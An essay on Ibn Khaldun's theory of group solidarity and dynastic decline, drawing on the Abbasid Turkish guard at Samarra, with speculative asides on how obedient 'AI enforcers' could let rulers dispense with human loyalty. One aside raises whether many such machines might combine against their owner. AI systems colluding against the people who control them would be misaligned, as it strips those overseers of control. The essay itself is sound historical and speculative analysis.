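# Ibn Khaldun's cycle of group solidarity and dynastic decline, and what AI enforcers could change

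## Ibn Khaldun and how group solidarity wins power

Ibn Khaldun (1332–1406) was a North African historian, judge and court official, best known for his theory of why dynasties rise and fall. He came from a family of politicians and scholars who had left Seville for Tunis, and the plague of 1348 killed both his parents and most of his teachers. Alatas (2013), in *Ibn Khaldun*, describes his career at several courts. In Tunis he wrote a formula of praise on official documents for a sultan who reigned in name only while the chamberlain governed. In Fez he joined the sultan's council of scholars, conspired to help a captive prince escape, and spent about two years in prison for it. After his release he served one claimant to the throne and then deserted him for another. In 1363 the sultan of Granada sent him as ambassador to Pedro the Cruel of Castile, who offered him his family's old property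 in Seville if he would stay, but Ibn Khaldun declined.

North African rulers increasingly wanted Ibn Khaldun to recruit tribes for them. From Biskra, in what is now Algeria, he recruited tribes for Abu Hammu, the sultan of Tlemcen. When the sultan of Morocco took Tlemcen, Ibn Khaldun recruited them against Abu Hammu. By 1375 he was back in Abu Hammu's service and was asked to recruit tribes again, but he withdrew to the fortress of Qala ben Salama. He wrote the *Muqaddimah* ("Introduction") there in five months of 1377, according to Rosen's *Ibn Khaldun and the Anthropological Enterprise*, as the opening to a long history of the Arabs and Berbers. He later moved to Cairo, where he served as a judge, and in 1401 he met the conqueror Tamerlane outside besieged Damascus. A tribal recruiter might arrive at the book's theory, which is that a group whose members will die for each other takes power.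 Its rulers later replace their own people with clients and hired soldiers, and within about three generations the dynasty is too weak to hold off the next such group.

Ibn Khaldun's theory rests on the fact that no ruler can enforce his orders alone. Rulers have always had to find people to collect taxes, guard the gates and march to the frontier, and keep them loyal, because these people can refuse, desert or change sides. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a ruler might stop needing anyone's loyalty, and some of what Ibn Khaldun describes might stop happening. Hardly anyone has written about Ibn Khaldun and AI together, so most comparisons are inferences from his text and depend on getting his original mechanism right.

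### The bond and what it wins

Ibn Khaldun's word for the bond is asabiyya. In section 1 of chapter 3 he explains it as "affection and willingness to fight and die for each other", and he holds that all strength in attack or defence comes from it. Franz Rosenthal, who made the complete English translation of 1958, renders the word as "group feeling" throughout. (The section numbers are those of the abridged edition of his translation.)

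Some critics find that rendering too static. Enan (2024), in *Sociology as Exposed by Ibn Khaldun*, translates asabiyya as "vitality". The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* uses "social cohesion", in a passage included for students in Madrasa Discourses' *1.3.7 Ibn Khaldūn, Muqaddima*. The historian Mohammed Talbi, in a French study of 1973, interpreted the word more broadly, as the force that holds a group together, the group's awareness of itself and of what it wants, and a tension that drives it "to seek power through conquest".

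Talbi has most of the text on his side. The bare definition leaves conquest out, but section 16 of chapter 2 is all about it: a group that has mastered its own members will, by its nature, try to master others. So the people who give a ruler his strength are the same people who would like to rule. This is where the quarrel over a word touches the question about machines. An AI system that fought well and wanted nothing for itself would supply one half of Talbi's asabiyya without the other. (The comparison is an inference. Nobody in the translation dispute had machines in mind.)

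The power to be won is royal authority (mulk in Arabic), which lets a ruler force people to obey. A tribal chief's followers obey him, but he cannot make them. Section 21 of chapter 3 lists the tests for royal authority: the holder dominates his subjects, collects taxes, sends out armies, protects the frontiers, and has nobody stronger above him. A provincial governor who rules his own people but obeys a sultan has only a defective version. A family can also keep the throne after losing royal authority, as the late Abbasid caliphs in Baghdad did when foreign commanders held all the power.

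A dynasty, or dawla, includes the ruling house, the group that brought it to power, and the state they run together. This is why some scholars translate dawla as "state".

### Where the solidarity comes from

Ibn Khaldun starts from the premise that a man who sees his brother's property will take it unless something restrains him. In a town, the government restrains him, and walls and troops keep strangers out. A desert camp has no walls or government, so respect for the elders keeps the peace inside it, and the young men have to fight off outsiders. In section 7 of chapter 2, he explains that they stay and fight because they are among relatives. A man with no kin beside him slinks off when the battle turns dangerous, because he is afraid nobody will stand by him.

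Relatives make the difference because, as Ibn Khaldun writes in section 8, people feel shame when someone close to them is injured or humiliated, and they want to step in. Close relatives need no prompting. Distant relatives partly forget the tie, but they remember enough of it that they would be ashamed to do nothing.

Ibn Khaldun thinks shared descent is useful only for the close contact it brings, not for the blood tie itself. In the same section he calls a pedigree "something imaginary and devoid of reality". Once people know their common ancestor only as a fact of remote history, that knowledge is of no use to them, and he dismisses studying it as a kind of game.

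If contact creates the bond, people who aren't related by blood can share it. Ibn Khaldun says clients and allies do, since living alongside a patron has much the same effect as common descent. In section 10, he describes how an outsider may join another tribe through an alliance, as a client, or after fleeing his own people because he committed a crime. His new tribe counts him as a member in feuds and in payments of blood money, and his origins are forgotten once everyone who remembered them has died. Section 13 gives the example of the Barmecides, a Persian family that had kept fire temples before serving the Abbasid caliphs. Their greatness in Baghdad came from their place beside the caliphs and owed nothing to their own ancestry.

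In Ibn Khaldun's account, outsiders can join a group fairly easily. As clients they share in their masters' solidarity, but they remain inferior to them, and in section 11 he denies that a man of outside descent can ever lead the group. He reasons that leadership passes down one branch, and that when it might have passed to the man's forebears, everybody still knew they were outsiders. This argument is a little too neat. According to section 10, an outsider whose origins have been forgotten is no longer an outsider, so Ibn Khaldun has to insist that the forgetting always comes too late for leadership to pass to his family.

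### Desert and city

Ibn Khaldun uses "desert people" broadly, to include grain farmers in small villages, mountain communities and shepherds, with the camel herders of the deep desert as the extreme case. They all live close to bare necessity. Sedentary people live in cities and towns and make their living from crafts and trade.

For Ibn Khaldun, the important difference between city people and the Bedouin is who does the fighting. City people have left their defence to a governor and his militia. They trust their walls and have stopped carrying weapons, and after a few generations they cannot look after themselves even on a journey. The Bedouin in section 5 have nobody else to defend them, so they go armed, nap in the saddle, and listen for distant barking. Ibn Khaldun insists that character comes from habit rather than birth, and that habit can replace whatever disposition a person began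 with.

City life also means living under laws, and in section 6 Ibn Khaldun argues that laws destroy courage. Punishing someone who cannot defend himself humiliates him and breaks his spirit. Even schooling has some of the same effect, since children grow up in fear and docility, and he gives students as his example of people who can scarcely defend themselves. He makes an exception for the companions of Muhammad, who obeyed strict religious laws without losing their fortitude because the restraint came from their own belief.

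The camel nomads' isolation also keeps their groups intact. They mix with no one, because nobody else wants to live on salty water and desert shrubs. The Arabs who moved into fertile country did mix with others. In Syria, some began to name themselves after districts, such as Damascus or Qinnasrin, as well as their tribes, and they lost their solidarity as their lineages blurred. This account, in section 9, seems to conflict with the remark about imaginary pedigrees. The two are consistent if an unmixed lineage is mainly a sign that the same people have gone on living and fighting side by side.

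His best illustration is the biblical story retold in section 18. Moses urged the Israelites to conquer Syria, and they refused because long servitude in Egypt had made them docile. God kept them in the desert for forty years, long enough for that generation to die out and for another to grow up that had known neither laws nor oppression. The children could fight, although they had the same ancestry as their parents and only the conditions had changed. Scripture can't test a social theory, but the example shows that Ibn Khaldun attributed the difference to those conditions.

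Ibn Khaldun is also critical of the Bedouin. In section 25, he describes Bedouin conquerors tearing down buildings for stones to prop up their cooking pots and stripping roofs for tent poles. He says each of them wants to lead, and hardly any would give way even to his father or brother. Such people are formidable in small groups but very hard to unite into a large one.

### From one tribe to a state

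In section 16 of chapter 2, Ibn Khaldun explains how group solidarity leads to power. Every group needs someone who can stop its members from fighting each other, and he can do so only if his own following is the strongest. A tribe usually contains several families, each with its own solidarity, and it splits unless one family's solidarity outweighs that of all the others combined. In section 10 of chapter 3, he compares this to a principle from the natural philosophy of his time, that elements blend only when one of them predominates.

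Once a family dominates its tribe, it tries to dominate neighbouring groups. If two groups are evenly matched, each keeps its own territory, which Ibn Khaldun thinks is the case for tribes and nations all over the earth. If one wins, the losers come into close contact with the winners and add to their strength. The enlarged group then aims higher, and it keeps growing through such victories until it is a match for the ruling dynasty.

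What happens then depends on the dynasty's condition. The newcomers take over if it has reached senility, Ibn Khaldun's word for the late state of a dynasty that has lost its solidarity and can no longer defend itself. A still-vigorous dynasty may instead take the rising group into its service, giving it an authority beneath the sovereign's, as the Turks had under the Abbasids. A group may also go no further because it meets an obstacle or settles for a comfortable share of somebody else's revenue. Rosen warns against reading the theory as simply deterministic, and he is plainly right about this part of it.

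The weak step is the absorption, because it is unclear why people who have just lost a war would feel any bond with the people who beat them. Contact turned the fugitive into a tribesman, but he had chosen to come. Ibn Khaldun himself gives counter-evidence in section 9 of chapter 3. After the Arabs defeated the Berber tribes of North Africa, the Berbers repeatedly rebelled and renounced Islam. Whenever one tribe perished, another just as unruly took its place. Iraq and Syria were much easier to conquer, because the population there was a mix of townspeople, and nobody could resist once the imperial troops had lost. On this evidence, conquest strengthens a group in some places and weakens it in others.

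### What religion adds

Shared belief is the closest Ibn Khaldun comes to an answer. A prophet or saint who wins over a quarrelsome people gives each of them an inner restraint, so they can submit to one another without losing pride. In section 4 of chapter 3, Ibn Khaldun reasons that people who want worldly things become jealous because they are after the same goods, and that this jealousy disappears when they turn toward God and share one aim. He concludes that dynasties with very wide power originate in religion.

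Ibn Khaldun argues that believers have an advantage in battle because they share a single purpose and will die for it. Their enemies may be many times as numerous, but they want different things, fear death and abandon each other. In section 5, he offers the early Muslim conquests as proof. He writes that armies of some 30,000 Muslims beat 120,000 Persians at al-Qadisiyya and 400,000 Byzantines at the Yarmuk. The Byzantine figure is hard to believe. Ibn Khaldun took it from an earlier historian, al-Waqidi, though elsewhere in the same book he scolds historians for accepting inflated army sizes. His argument depends only on the Muslims having beaten larger forces.

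Religion strengthens group solidarity but cannot replace it. If the faith weakens, a dynasty is left with its group's own strength, and it can lose to peoples with a stronger bond whom it had beaten only with religion's help. In section 6, Ibn Khaldun adds that a religious movement fails without a group behind it. Even prophets needed the protection of their people. He is scathing about preachers and jurists who rise against unjust rulers with only a good cause and a crowd. Early in the fourteenth century, a man called al-Abbas gathered followers among the Ghumara, a Berber people, took the town of Badis by force, and was dead forty days after he began. Ibn Khaldun recommends medical treatment for such rebels if they are mad, and beatings, execution or ridicule if they are not. Madrasa Discourses quotes a fair summary: cohesion arises spontaneously in tribes and small kin groups, and a religious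 ideology can intensify and enlarge it.

### Why numbers set the limits

A group that has won a state must then hold it, and its size limits how much territory it can hold. In section 7 of chapter 3, Ibn Khaldun points out that the people who founded the dynasty have to spread themselves over its provinces and borders to keep out enemies, collect taxes and enforce the law. To illustrate his reasoning with invented figures, suppose a province takes a thousand loyal men to hold. A group of thirty thousand can then hold thirty provinces. It can conquer a thirty-first only by leaving somewhere unguarded, which invites attack and lowers the dynasty's standing among its neighbours. In his account, this is why the Arab conquests stopped. The Arabs had been a very large group, 110,000 strong on Muhammad's last expedition alone, and they overran everything from Spain to western India until they had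 no more men to send.

A dynasty's power weakens with distance from its centre, so a declining dynasty loses its outer territory first. Losing the centre does far more damage. When the Muslims took Ctesiphon, the Persian capital, the whole empire dissolved, and the provinces its last king still held were no use to him. The Byzantine empire survived the loss of Syria because it still held Constantinople.

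In Section 8, Ibn Khaldun extends the argument from how large a dynasty can grow to how long it lasts. A dynasty with a large following holds many provinces, and because each takes time to break away, the dynasty lasts longer. This claim is much less well supported than the limit on size. It works only if the provinces break away one after another, and Ibn Khaldun himself gives Persia as an example of an empire that fell all at once. His evidence is also weak. He says the Arab Muslim dynasty lasted longest of all the Muslim dynasties, but he gets that result by counting the Abbasids in Baghdad and the Umayyads in Spain as one dynasty, though the Abbasids had overthrown the Umayyads in the east.

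Either way, the state runs out of people who will stand guard far from home and not change sides. A ruler cannot order more of them, because their loyalty takes years of contact and shared hardship to form, and conquest adds to their number only where the defeated come to support the ruler. AI enforcers, meaning AI systems that do the work of soldiers, police or officials, with or without robotic bodies, would remove this limit if they could hold a province, because whoever controlled the factories and computers could make more of them. This extrapolates from Ibn Khaldun, who never imagined that a garrison could be manufactured. On his reasoning, though, the size of such a state would depend on money and supply rather than on the number of people willing to die for its ruler.

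## How rulers replace their own people with clients and hired soldiers

Most of the men who garrison a new state helped win it, and they expect a share of the gains. In section 17 of chapter 3 of *The Muqaddimah*, Ibn Khaldun describes a founder who needed his own group to take power and at first rules through it. His kinsmen put down revolts, collect taxes, serve as viziers (chief ministers), and have a say in everything important.

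The second of Ibn Khaldun's five stages in a dynasty's life begins when the ruler claims all the glory for himself and pushes his people away "with the palms of his hands". Ibn Khaldun thinks this is in the nature of royal authority, since the head of the dominant family eventually uses his advantage.

The ruler's relatives then become his enemies, because they want back the rank they were used to. He needs protection from them and looks for it among people who are not his kin. He gives these newcomers the vizierate, the command of the army and the collection of taxes, along with titles he would not grant to his own family. A medieval poet argued for this in lines that Daniel Pipes uses as an epigraph to *Slave Soldiers and Islam* (1981): "One obedient slave is better than three hundred sons". The poet's reason is that sons are waiting for their father to die, whereas the slave wants glory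 for his master.

### Why the dynasty is doomed

Ibn Khaldun writes that the promotion of outsiders "announces the destruction of the dynasty", although he calls them the ruler's closest friends and most sincere advisers and says they would give their lives for him. The dynasty is in danger because the ruler's power rested on a large group of armed men who would fight for one another, and he has turned that group against himself. They hate him for his contempt and wait for his luck to change. Each generation makes the quarrel worse, and Ibn Khaldun sees no hope of a cure.

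If the ruler keeps his relatives in office, they are strong enough to replace him and think they have a right to. But if he dismisses them, he loses the strength that keeps everyone else in check.

Ibn Khaldun's own example gives his argument little support. He contrasts the Umayyad caliphs of Damascus, who relied on Arab commanders such as al-Hajjaj, with the Abbasids, who overthrew them and later gave the vizierate to Persians such as the Barmecides. *The Decline and Fall of the First Muslim Empire* (Kennedy 2004) dates the Umayyad caliphate from 661 to 750 and has the Abbasids keeping at least some real power from 750 until 935. So the Abbasids dropped their Arab supporters and still lasted about twice as long as the Umayyads, who kept theirs.

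Ibn Khaldun has an answer of sorts in section 2 of the same chapter. Once a family has ruled for several generations, its subjects forget how it came to power. Obeying it becomes an article of faith, and they will fight for it as they would for their religion. The family can then rely on clients, or on tribes of other descent that have attached themselves to it. Balássy and Sziládi (2026) make a similar point about institutions in *Ibn Khaldún és a hatalom ciklikus természete*, a Hungarian article on legal theory. On their reading, institutions first preserve a dynasty's power and later conceal how weak its social support has become.

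Sections 2 and 17 are compatible if the loss of solidarity eventually destroys a dynasty but habit can delay its fall. But this makes the theory harder to test, because its defenders can say of any surviving dynasty that it hasn't fallen yet.

### Old clients and late recruits

In section 18, Ibn Khaldun ranks a ruler's followers by when they joined him. The best are those who attached themselves to his family before it had any power. They grew up with its members and shared their dangers, and a tribe at this stage rarely distinguishes clients from relatives. Eventually, other people assume the clients are relatives, which strengthens the bond.

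Ibn Khaldun argues that followers who join after the conquest have a weaker bond with the ruler, for two reasons. A king must maintain his rank, so he begins to distinguish master from client and client from kinsman, which nobody did before. People also remember when the new followers arrived, so they can see that these men aren't family. Ibn Khaldun regards them as equivalent to strangers and expects less co-operation from them.

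Near its end, a dynasty recruits people who really are strangers. Ibn Khaldun says the words "followers" and "clients" usually refer to those who joined earlier, while these last recruits are only "servants" and "helpers". They hold a humble position and never win the glory of the early clients, because they join when the dynasty is about to fall.

The ruler replaces good followers with worse ones because his old clients have become as troublesome as his relatives were. They grew up with him, knew his father and grandfather, and are close to the great men of his house, so they look at him much as his own kin do. They become proud and stop obeying. The late recruits have no such memories, and they know that he has only just begun to favour them.

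The closeness that makes a follower willing to die for a ruler also makes him presumptuous, so each time the ruler replaces proud followers with humble ones, he gets a weaker bond. Ibn Khaldun knew of no follower who was that dependable and yet made no claims on the ruler. An AI enforcer that obeyed completely and claimed nothing would escape this trade-off, though that is an inference from the logic of section 18.

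In section 17 the ruler's new friends would die for him, but in section 18 the followers he acquires after taking power are hardly better than strangers. Perhaps the devotion in section 17 is dependence. A man whom the ruler has raised from nothing will lose everything if the ruler's family regains power, so he has a strong reason to fight them but much less reason to tolerate a ruler who can no longer pay him.

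### Ministers behind the curtain

After a ruler has shut out his own people, his household can shut him out of power too. According to Section 19, this usually happens when a child or a weak man inherits the throne and someone else, perhaps one of his father's viziers or a client, has to govern for him. This guardian keeps the boy away from his people and surrounds him with pleasures. He teaches him that a king's work is to sit on the throne, shake hands, be called Sire and keep company with the women of the harem, and that the vizier should inspect the army, manage the money and defend the frontier. The boy grows up believing this, and the vizier passes the real power on to his own children.

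Ibn Khaldun had started his career in Tunis under a sultan of this kind, and he lists other cases. Kafur governed Egypt for the Ikhshidid princes, and al-Mansur ibn Abi Amir did the same in Muslim Spain. The Buyids, a family from Daylam, near the Caspian Sea, controlled the caliphs in Baghdad. A few princes see what has happened and kill or dismiss their keepers, but most have grown up in luxury among wet nurses and have no wish to lead.

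A story Kennedy tells shows the method from the minister's side. In 908 the vizier in Baghdad consulted an ambitious bureaucrat, Ibn al-Furat, about choosing a new caliph. Ibn al-Furat begged him to avoid anyone who knew one man's house, another's fortune and a third's gardens, or who had any experience of politics. The court chose al-Muqtadir, a boy. The exact words may be the chronicler's, but the choice fits the advice.

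A minister with this much power still does not call himself king. Ibn Khaldun explains in section 20 that any solidarity the minister can draw on is subordinate to that of the royal house. If he took the ruler's titles or emblems, the ruler's family and tribe would resent it and try to take them for themselves, and he would fall at once. So he claims to be carrying out the ruler's decisions, and hides behind the curtain that the ruler's ancestors put up to keep their own tribe at a distance.

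The observation holds up well. Kennedy finds that in the two centuries after 750 nobody from outside the Abbasid family became caliph in Iraq, even when generals and officials had all the power. Ibn Khaldun's explanation is less convincing. He says the ruler's own group would punish a usurper, but by his own account the Arab solidarity behind the Abbasids had gone by the middle of the ninth century, so there was hardly any group left to do so. The habit of obedience described in section 2 explains the ministers' caution better, since subjects who believed that only an Abbasid could be caliph would have refused anyone else.

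### The Turkish guard at Samarra

Ibn Khaldun dates the end of Arab solidarity under the Abbasids to the reigns of al-Mu'tasim (833–842) and his son al-Wathiq (842–847). He says the two caliphs tried to keep power by relying on Persian, Turkish and other clients, who then gained control of the provinces and finally of the caliphs.

The early Abbasids shared power widely within their family, whose branches held governorships at Basra, at Kufa and in Syria. Their army came from Khurasan, in the north-east of the empire, and the soldiers' descendants in Baghdad were known as the Abna', or "sons". The arrangement broke down after the caliph Harun al-Rashid died in 809, when two of his sons, al-Amin and al-Ma'mun, fought a long civil war. Al-Ma'mun won with fresh troops from Khurasan, while most of the old army sided with al-Amin. Kennedy infers that the court wanted a new army without the rivalries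 that had caused the war. Al-Ma'mun and his successors also stopped appointing relatives as governors, and most Abbasid princes from then on lived in palaces with nothing to do.

Al-Mu'tasim, another of Harun's sons, built the new army. He had started collecting Turkish slaves from beyond the frontier in Central Asia while his brother was still caliph (Crone 1980, *Slaves on Horses*). According to the Ashmolean's *Abbasid Ceramics*, his guard began with 4,000 Turks and his army reportedly grew to nearly 70,000, though the larger figure may be unreliable. The people of Baghdad thought the troops brutal and clashed with them more and more often. According to Novák (1995), in *Die „Samarra“-Zeit als Wendepunkt der islamischen Geschichte*, the caliph decided to leave because this violence made him feel threatened. In 836 he moved the court and the guard to Samarra, a new city up the Tigris.

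Crone compares Samarra to a ghetto and a harem. The caliph imported wives for the soldiers and kept their families apart from everyone else. One commander, Bugha, had to ask what the trial of the theologian Ibn Hanbal was about, though it was one of the great public controversies of the time. Crone reads this ignorance as deliberate, because a soldier who belonged nowhere and had no views on public questions would do as his master told him.

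At first the policy worked. The new troops restored the caliph's authority in Egypt, did well against the Byzantines at Amorion, and subdued Armenia in 851–852 so thoroughly that people there long remembered it. Kennedy thinks al-Mu'tasim and al-Mutawakkil, who reigned from 847, probably had more absolute authority than any caliph before them. Section 18 gives no reason to expect such results from late recruits with a weak bond.

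The generals had meanwhile begun to choose the caliphs. When al-Wathiq died in 847, two Turkish commanders, Itakh and Wasif, joined the vizier and the chief judge in picking a successor. According to the online encyclopedia Surf Wiki, they chose al-Mutawakkil because they hoped he would be easy to manage. Instead, he set about destroying them. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Al Mutawakkil*, he had Itakh arrested in 849 for falling on top of him during a drinking session. Itakh died of thirst in prison.

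Al-Mutawakkil had regained power, which Ibn Khaldun says secluded rulers almost never do, but he still lived among the guard. In 861 a group of Turkish officers killed him in his palace and then helped raise his son al-Muntasir to the throne. The poet who preferred slaves to sons had not considered that both might gain from killing the ruler. Al-Tabari, a historian who lived through these years, tells the story at length in *Incipient Decline*.

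Bielakowski (2019) lists the caliphs of the next nine years with the dates of their deaths. None of the first four lasted long.

| Caliph | Came to power | How his reign ended |
|---|---|---|
| al-Muntasir | 861 | Died in 862, after barely a year |
| al-Musta'in | 862 | Lost a civil war to al-Mu'tazz and died in 866 |
| al-Mu'tazz | 866 | Soldiers killed him in 869 when he could not pay them |
| al-Muhtadi | 869 | Turkish soldiers killed him in 870 |
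| al-Mu'tamid | 870 | Reigned until his death in 892 |

The translator's foreword to al-Tabari's *The Crisis of the 'Abbasid Caliphate* attributes the deaths of the first three to the same group of officers who had killed al-Mutawakkil. Al-Muhtadi tried to free himself from the Turks by turning what was left of the Abna', whom his family had dropped, against them, but he was about fifty years too late. By the time al-Mu'tamid restored some order, a Turkish governor, Ibn Tulun, was making himself independent in Egypt, and the caliphate had lost most of Iran.

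### Did the caliphs have a loyal people to lose?

Ibn Khaldun uses the Abbasids as an example of rulers who set their own people aside, promote outsiders and end up under their control. The first difficulty with this example is identifying the Abbasids' own people. He says they lost the solidarity of the Arabs, but the troops who put them in power in 750 were Persian-speaking soldiers from Khurasan. Their relatives were not a dependable support either, since a quarrel between two brothers had torn the empire apart.

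Crone argues that the Abbasids never had the backing that Ibn Khaldun thinks they threw away when they grew jealous of a loyal group and abandoned it. They meant the Abna' to be an aristocracy for the whole empire, but hardly anyone outside Baghdad accepted them. Syria never came to support the dynasty, and even in Khurasan many saw its officials as foreigners. In Crone's account, caliphs began to rely on freed slaves and foreign recruits under al-Mahdi (775–785), well before al-Mu'tasim, because most of their subjects did not regard them as legitimate and these were the only people they could command.

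Crone points out that Christian states could also obtain slaves, and some of their rulers liked the idea of copying their Muslim neighbours, yet none of them built slave armies. If royal jealousy were enough to produce such armies, they should have appeared wherever a king could afford them. This only partly undermines Ibn Khaldun, because his argument requires outsiders but not necessarily slaves, and Crone agrees that northern Europe had foreign mercenaries. But she does show that slave armies need a more local explanation than the nature of royal authority.

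Crone also thinks Ibn Khaldun saw history from the conquering tribe's side. Chinese scholars, who had their own cyclical theory, counted it as a gain when barbarian conquerors lost their rough habits, because the conquerors were acquiring the virtues that government required. It never occurred to Ibn Khaldun that a dynasty might become stronger by settling down. According to Crone, he had no example of this because settled society in the Muslim states he knew had withdrawn from politics and left it to soldiers and tribes.

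### What bound the guards together

Historians also disagree about what kind of soldiers al-Mu'tasim had. The older view is that they were the first large force of mamluks in the heart of the empire. A mamluk was a soldier bought as a slave, trained in his master's household and usually freed to serve him. Crone says the system was designed to produce "military automata", men with no public life apart from their master's.

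Matthew Gordon, in his 2001 book on the Samarra Turks, accepts that they were slave soldiers but divides them into two groups. As Schull (2004) summarises it in *Matthew S. Gordon, The Breaking of a Thousand Swords*, the leaders had lived in Baghdad for years and absorbed its ways, while the rest had recently arrived from the steppe and were Muslim in little more than name. Ibn Khaldun similarly distinguishes older followers from later ones, but in his version the later recruits push the older ones aside, whereas at Samarra both groups served together. Schull doubts that the soldiers were slaves at all, because they drew salaries and held high office, and the sources use a word for them that can mean free clients.

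Étienne de la Vaissière goes further, arguing that the caliph brought in skilled adult troops from Central Asia under their own nobles. According to Zouache (2012), a review of *Samarcande et Samarra*, he argues that no text on the purchases mentions boys and that archaeologists have found no barracks at Samarra where boys could have trained. De la Vaissière dates the true mamluk system to later in the century, after those troops had murdered several caliphs and the court decided that only slavery would guarantee obedience. Zouache finds some of the population figures behind this argument unconvincing but accepts the later date. The evidence is thin on both sides, and the older view depends largely on two passages in one ninth-century geographer.

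The dispute matters for Ibn Khaldun's theory because, if the guards came with their own nobles, al-Mu'tasim had hired groups with existing leaders and ties rather than isolated individuals. Even if he bought his soldiers one at a time, they would soon have formed ties in Samarra. Ibn Khaldun says solidarity comes from living together and facing death together, and the caliph had put thousands of armed men in a city where they did both. SUNY Press, in its description of Gordon's *The Breaking of a Thousand Swords*, calls them members of a community, settled through land grants and appointments to office. On Ibn Khaldun's principles, the caliph had created a new group whose solidarity did not include him.

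The soldiers acted like such a group, although not always a united one. In 869 the rank and file rebelled against their commanders as well as the court, because they resented how far the commanders had risen above them. Ibn Khaldun describes founders' kinsmen turning on a leader for much the same reason.

Crone's 1980 remarks about automata suggest a comparison with AI enforcers, though she was not thinking of robots. Al-Mu'tasim had removed his soldiers' outside loyalties, but they were still dangerous because they needed to eat and could make plans together. A machine would not need wages for itself. The history of Samarra doesn't settle whether many machines could combine against their owner.

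### The price of a guard

Kennedy sees the soldiers' wages as the main weakness. Earlier caliphs had also paid their troops, but many of those men had land, relatives and standing in the provinces. The Turks had only their pay, so they could not tolerate a cut or a dismissal, and any shortage of money quickly became a political crisis. (The land grants Gordon describes suggest that at least some of them had other income, so Kennedy may overstate their dependence.) The government could not borrow on the scale it needed. In an emergency it could only extract money from its own officials, using threats or torture if necessary.

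Al-Tabari relays a report that the army's annual pay was twice the land tax of the whole realm, at a time when many provinces had stopped contributing. In 867 Wasif, one of the generals who had helped choose al-Mutawakkil, told soldiers demanding money to "eat dirt" because he had no money for them. Two years later al-Mu'tazz needed 50,000 dinars to satisfy the troops. His mother, who was very rich, refused to help, and the troops killed him.

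Kennedy agrees with Ibn Khaldun that the caliphs had cut themselves off, but he thinks what they lost was political connections. The princes and local notables who used to govern the provinces had given people there a patron or neighbour in the regime, and a reason to want it to survive. The Turkish guard had no such ties to people in Egypt or Fars. Losing those connections would have hurt the caliphs even if none of the notables had ever been willing to die for them.

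Events after 870 support Kennedy's view. The court reduced the army and balanced the budget, and two caliphs at the end of the century are said to have run small surpluses. Troops of the new type put down a long rebellion in southern Iraq. Ibn Khaldun said a dynasty in this condition could not recover, but this one partly recovered for more than thirty years while still employing the outsiders.

The recovery gives Ibn Khaldun some support, though. It owed much to al-Muwaffaq, the caliph's brother and the one Abbasid prince of the period with a real political career, and his son led the troops against the rebels. So the dynasty did best when members of the ruling family again commanded its soldiers. The improvement ended under al-Muqtadir, the boy the court had chosen for his inexperience. Army spending again exceeded revenue, the caliphs had no popular support, and in 935 a general named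 Ibn Ra'iq took what remained of their power.

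## How comfort, cost and the passing of generations weaken a dynasty

The Abbasid caliphs' trouble with soldiers' pay fits a wider claim in *The Muqaddimah* that winning power changes how a ruling group lives in ways that eventually make the group lose it. In section 10 of chapter 3, Ibn Khaldun describes three tendencies of royal authority. The ruler claims all the glory for himself, his people acquire expensive tastes, and they come to prefer peace and quiet. Their effort was aimed at winning a kingdom, so they stop once they have one. They build castles, put in running water and plant gardens. Section 11 explains how each tendency leads to the dynasty's senility.

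### Glory, luxury and ease

Ibn Khaldun writes that while the whole group shared the glory, its members thought it sweet to die in pursuit of it. When the ruler keeps the glory and much of the property for himself, they lose their reason to fight, and they lose heart. Their sons, who have never known anything else, regard their allowances as the government's payment for military service, and Ibn Khaldun remarks that "a person would rarely hire himself out to sacrifice his life".

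This seems to conflict with section 17, where the ruler's relatives hate him and wait for a chance to take power back. Men too dispirited to care about fame seem unlikely to plot. The two descriptions are easier to reconcile if they apply to different generations, with fathers who resent what they have lost and sons who no longer miss it.

Luxury weakens a dynasty by leading its members to spend more than they receive, which ruins the poorer ones. When the ruler tells members to help pay for a war, they cannot. He then confiscates their property and keeps it or gives it to his own children and supporters, which impoverishes the members he relies on.

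The ruler also runs short of money, because he has to raise allowances to keep up with his people's habits while his revenue stays the same. New customs duties bring in more, but Ibn Khaldun says they also reach a limit. To use invented figures, suppose a ruler has a fixed revenue of 1,000,000 dinars a year and spends all of it on soldiers. He can support 50,000 men at 20 dinars each, 40,000 at 25 dinars, and only 25,000 at 40 dinars. In Ibn Khaldun's account the raises continue, "a third and a fourth time", until the army is as small as it can be and the neighbours attack.

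Ibn Khaldun would reject the objection that 25,000 well-paid men could do the work of 50,000 poor ones, because he thinks the extra money buys comfort, and comfort makes soldiers worse. A more serious difficulty is that in section 11 he says the number of soldiers falls, but in section 37 he lists their growing number among the reasons a ruler late in a dynasty needs money.

A dynasty's army may grow before it shrinks. In section 14, Ibn Khaldun argues that luxury strengthens a dynasty at first, because prosperous people have more children and the ruler can attract more clients. As proof, he says that the Arabs numbered about 150,000 under the Prophet and the early caliphs, and that al-Mu'tasim later besieged Amorion with 900,000 men. He trusts this figure far too much when he writes that it "can hardly fail being correct".

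The founders of a dynasty are dangerous because they are energetic, eager for plunder and able to find their way through a wilderness. Their descendants grow up in comfort and lose these qualities. They can still ride and handle weapons, but only that skill and their emblems distinguish them from ordinary townspeople. A ruler can delay the consequences by recruiting fighters from a tougher group. Ibn Khaldun says that the Almohads, a Berber dynasty, gained a new life by recruiting Arabs and other Berbers instead of their own people.

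All three routes depend on what people want and what they are used to. An AI enforcer would have no taste for silk and no soft upbringing, so it would not decline by these routes, although its owner still could. (This is an inference, and it leaves open what else might go wrong with such a machine.)

### How conquerors learn to live well

Conquerors learn luxury from the people they conquer. According to stories in section 13, the Arabs who overran Persia mistook a pillow for a bundle of rags and used the Persian king's camphor as salt in their dough. They then enslaved the old dynasty's subjects, picked out the skilled craftsmen and learned from them.

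About two centuries later the caliph al-Ma'mun married a woman named Buran. Her father gave the most important guests lumps of musk wrapped in papers that each granted the holder an estate. The caliph gave the bride a thousand rubies, and 30,000 boats carried guests up and down the Tigris. These numbers are probably no more reliable than the one for Amorion, but they show how much Ibn Khaldun thought a ruling people's way of life could change.

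Ibn Khaldun thinks each generation tries to outdo the one before, and each dynasty takes over the habits of its predecessor. The Umayyads and Abbasids adopted the Persians' way of life, and the Turks and Mongols adopted the Abbasids'. If this is right, later dynasties should soften faster than earlier ones, because they inherit more luxury. He does not draw that conclusion, and gives all dynasties roughly the same lifespan.

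### Three generations and five stages

That span is three generations of forty years each, or 120 years. In section 12 Ibn Khaldun takes the number 120 from physicians and astrologers, who considered it the natural limit of a human life. He takes forty from the Israelites' years in the desert.

The arithmetic looks too neat. Ibn Khaldun says forty years is the average life of an individual, but a few lines earlier he says Muslims live for sixty or seventy. If a generation lasted thirty years, the same reasoning would give a dynasty of three generations ninety years.

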